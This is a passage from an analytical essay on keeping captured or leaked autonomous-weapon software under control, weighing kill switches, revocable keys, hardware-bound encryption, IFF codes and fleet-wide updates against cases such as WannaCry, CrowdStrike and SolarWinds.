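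In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has captured the machine, as long as the enemy does not have the key. Designers of autonomous weapons could likewise require that a weapon remain safe to use even if the enemy has its software. This requirement is harder to meet with a learned recogniser. The owner of a captured cipher machine can restore security by changing the key, but a recogniser has no equivalent of a key. Retraining it may remove the flaw that the enemy found but leave others that the enemy can find in the old copy.

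### Controls on a copy in someone else's hands

An owner can still control a lost copy if the copy needs something that the owner can withhold. WannaCry had a similar control, but nobody owned it. Before locking a computer, the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. On the evening of 12 May 2017 a security researcher registered the address, and WannaCry stopped locking devices. The National Audit Office thought the attack could otherwise have caused more disruption. But anyone who can edit such a program can remove the check, and the switch then no longer works. EternalRocks, which also used stolen NSA tools that year, had no such switch.

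The same reasoning applies to the measures that people propose for weapons.

| Measure | Weapon still with its owner | Captured weapon | Software that someone has extracted and decrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Removes a known flaw | No effect | No effect |
| Revocable key | Stops the weapon when its key is not renewed | Works once the weapon no longer holds a valid key | No effect |
| Expiry date | Makes regular renewal necessary | Works until the captor resets the clock or removes the check | No effect once the captor removes the check |
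| Binding to one chip | Prevents ordinary copying | Slows the captor down | No effect |
| New identification codes | Lets friendly forces recognise the weapon | Friendly forces stop recognising it | The software runs, but cannot pass as friendly |

Only new identification codes help in the last column, because friendly forces check the codes with their own equipment. A captor can alter the stolen device but still won't know the new codes. Armed forces already change the codes of IFF devices regularly for this reason. New codes don't stop the enemy from running or studying the software.

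Nuclear weapons have locks called permissive action links, which stop them from working without the right code. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and they quote the former security official Jason Matheny, who wants to find "the permissive action link for AI". The nuclear locks work well partly because each is built deep into a single object, so a thief who damages the bomb while trying to open it has no second bomb to try. Software lacks this protection because a thief can make 1,000 copies of a locked file, attack each in a different way, and distribute the unlocked version after one success.

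Encryption can still make the file useless to someone who has no key. But a weapon has to decrypt its software to run it, so one captured in working order may contain both the program and the key. Engineers can put the key in a chip designed to resist reading, which ties the software to that piece of hardware. This is probably the best protection for a captured weapon, but it is not permanent. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo describes an old attack on RSA, a common encryption method. Two steps in its calculations use different amounts of electricity, so an attacker who measured the power use could work out the secret key within minutes. Chip designers know about such attacks and build in defences, but a captor can spend years on one chip in a laboratory.

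Short-lived keys would limit the damage further. If a drone needs a new key every 24 hours and erases the old one, a captor has at most a day to use the drone or extract its software, provided the erasure works. But an enemy who blocks key delivery for a day can ground the whole fleet. A longer-lasting key makes jamming less effective but gives a captor more time. Daily keys would be practical for a patrol drone that returns to base every evening, but not for an underwater weapon that has to stay silent for months.

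These measures are still worth having because they may delay an enemy until the software has lost some of its value. Klyman and Piliero conclude more broadly that governments cannot contain AI and should therefore concentrate on restraining how states use it. Such agreements can influence a government that wants to avoid a war, but they do little to restrain criminals or a government like the one that released NotPetya.

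### Updates that reach every unit at once

After a leak, the owner can still make its own weapons safer by correcting the flaw that the enemy is likely to find and sending the correction to the whole fleet. The faster the update arrives, the less time the enemy has to exploit the flaw. But a system that can change every weapon within minutes is itself tightly coupled, and a faulty update can do as much damage as the enemy.

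On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed customers' Windows computers. Its program Falcon watches for intruders on those computers, and the company often sends it new detection rules. Shortly after four in the morning, Greenwich time, it sent out a file that made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data when the program had been given only 20. Falcon then read a part of memory that it shouldn't have, which caused the crash.

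CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed each time they restarted, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to go from machine to machine and delete the file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

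The accident has some of the features that Perrow described. The mismatch between 20 and 21 had been harmless for months because earlier files had not made real use of the last item. A separate program that should have rejected the faulty file had its own fault and let it through. Even without foreseeing this combination, CrowdStrike could have prevented most of the damage by sending the rules to a small group of computers first, as it began to do afterwards.

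An enemy can also attack through the update system. In an operation that began in 2019, hackers whom investigators linked to Russian intelligence hid a back door in updates from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations downloaded the updates, and the hackers then singled out more than 200 of them, including the Pentagon, for closer attention. Nevo says the hackers had about 14 months of undetected access. Computers normally check a digital signature to confirm that an update comes from the right company, but this gives no protection if the attackers are already inside that company's systems. An enemy could use the same method to take control of a fleet of armed drones without capturing any of them.

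Armed forces can require a second organisation to approve each update, keep the previous version on board, and let a crew restore it without a network connection. They can also stagger updates, but after a leak, the weapons still waiting for the update have a flaw that the enemy may know about. Suppose an update has a 1 percent chance of disabling the fleet, and a two-week trial on a few weapons would reveal the fault. If a successful enemy attack would be as bad as a failed update, the trial is worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack is below about 0.5 percent a week. The chance may well be that low in peacetime. In a war against an enemy that already has the software, commanders might reasonably decide to update every weapon at once and accept the risk of disabling all of them.
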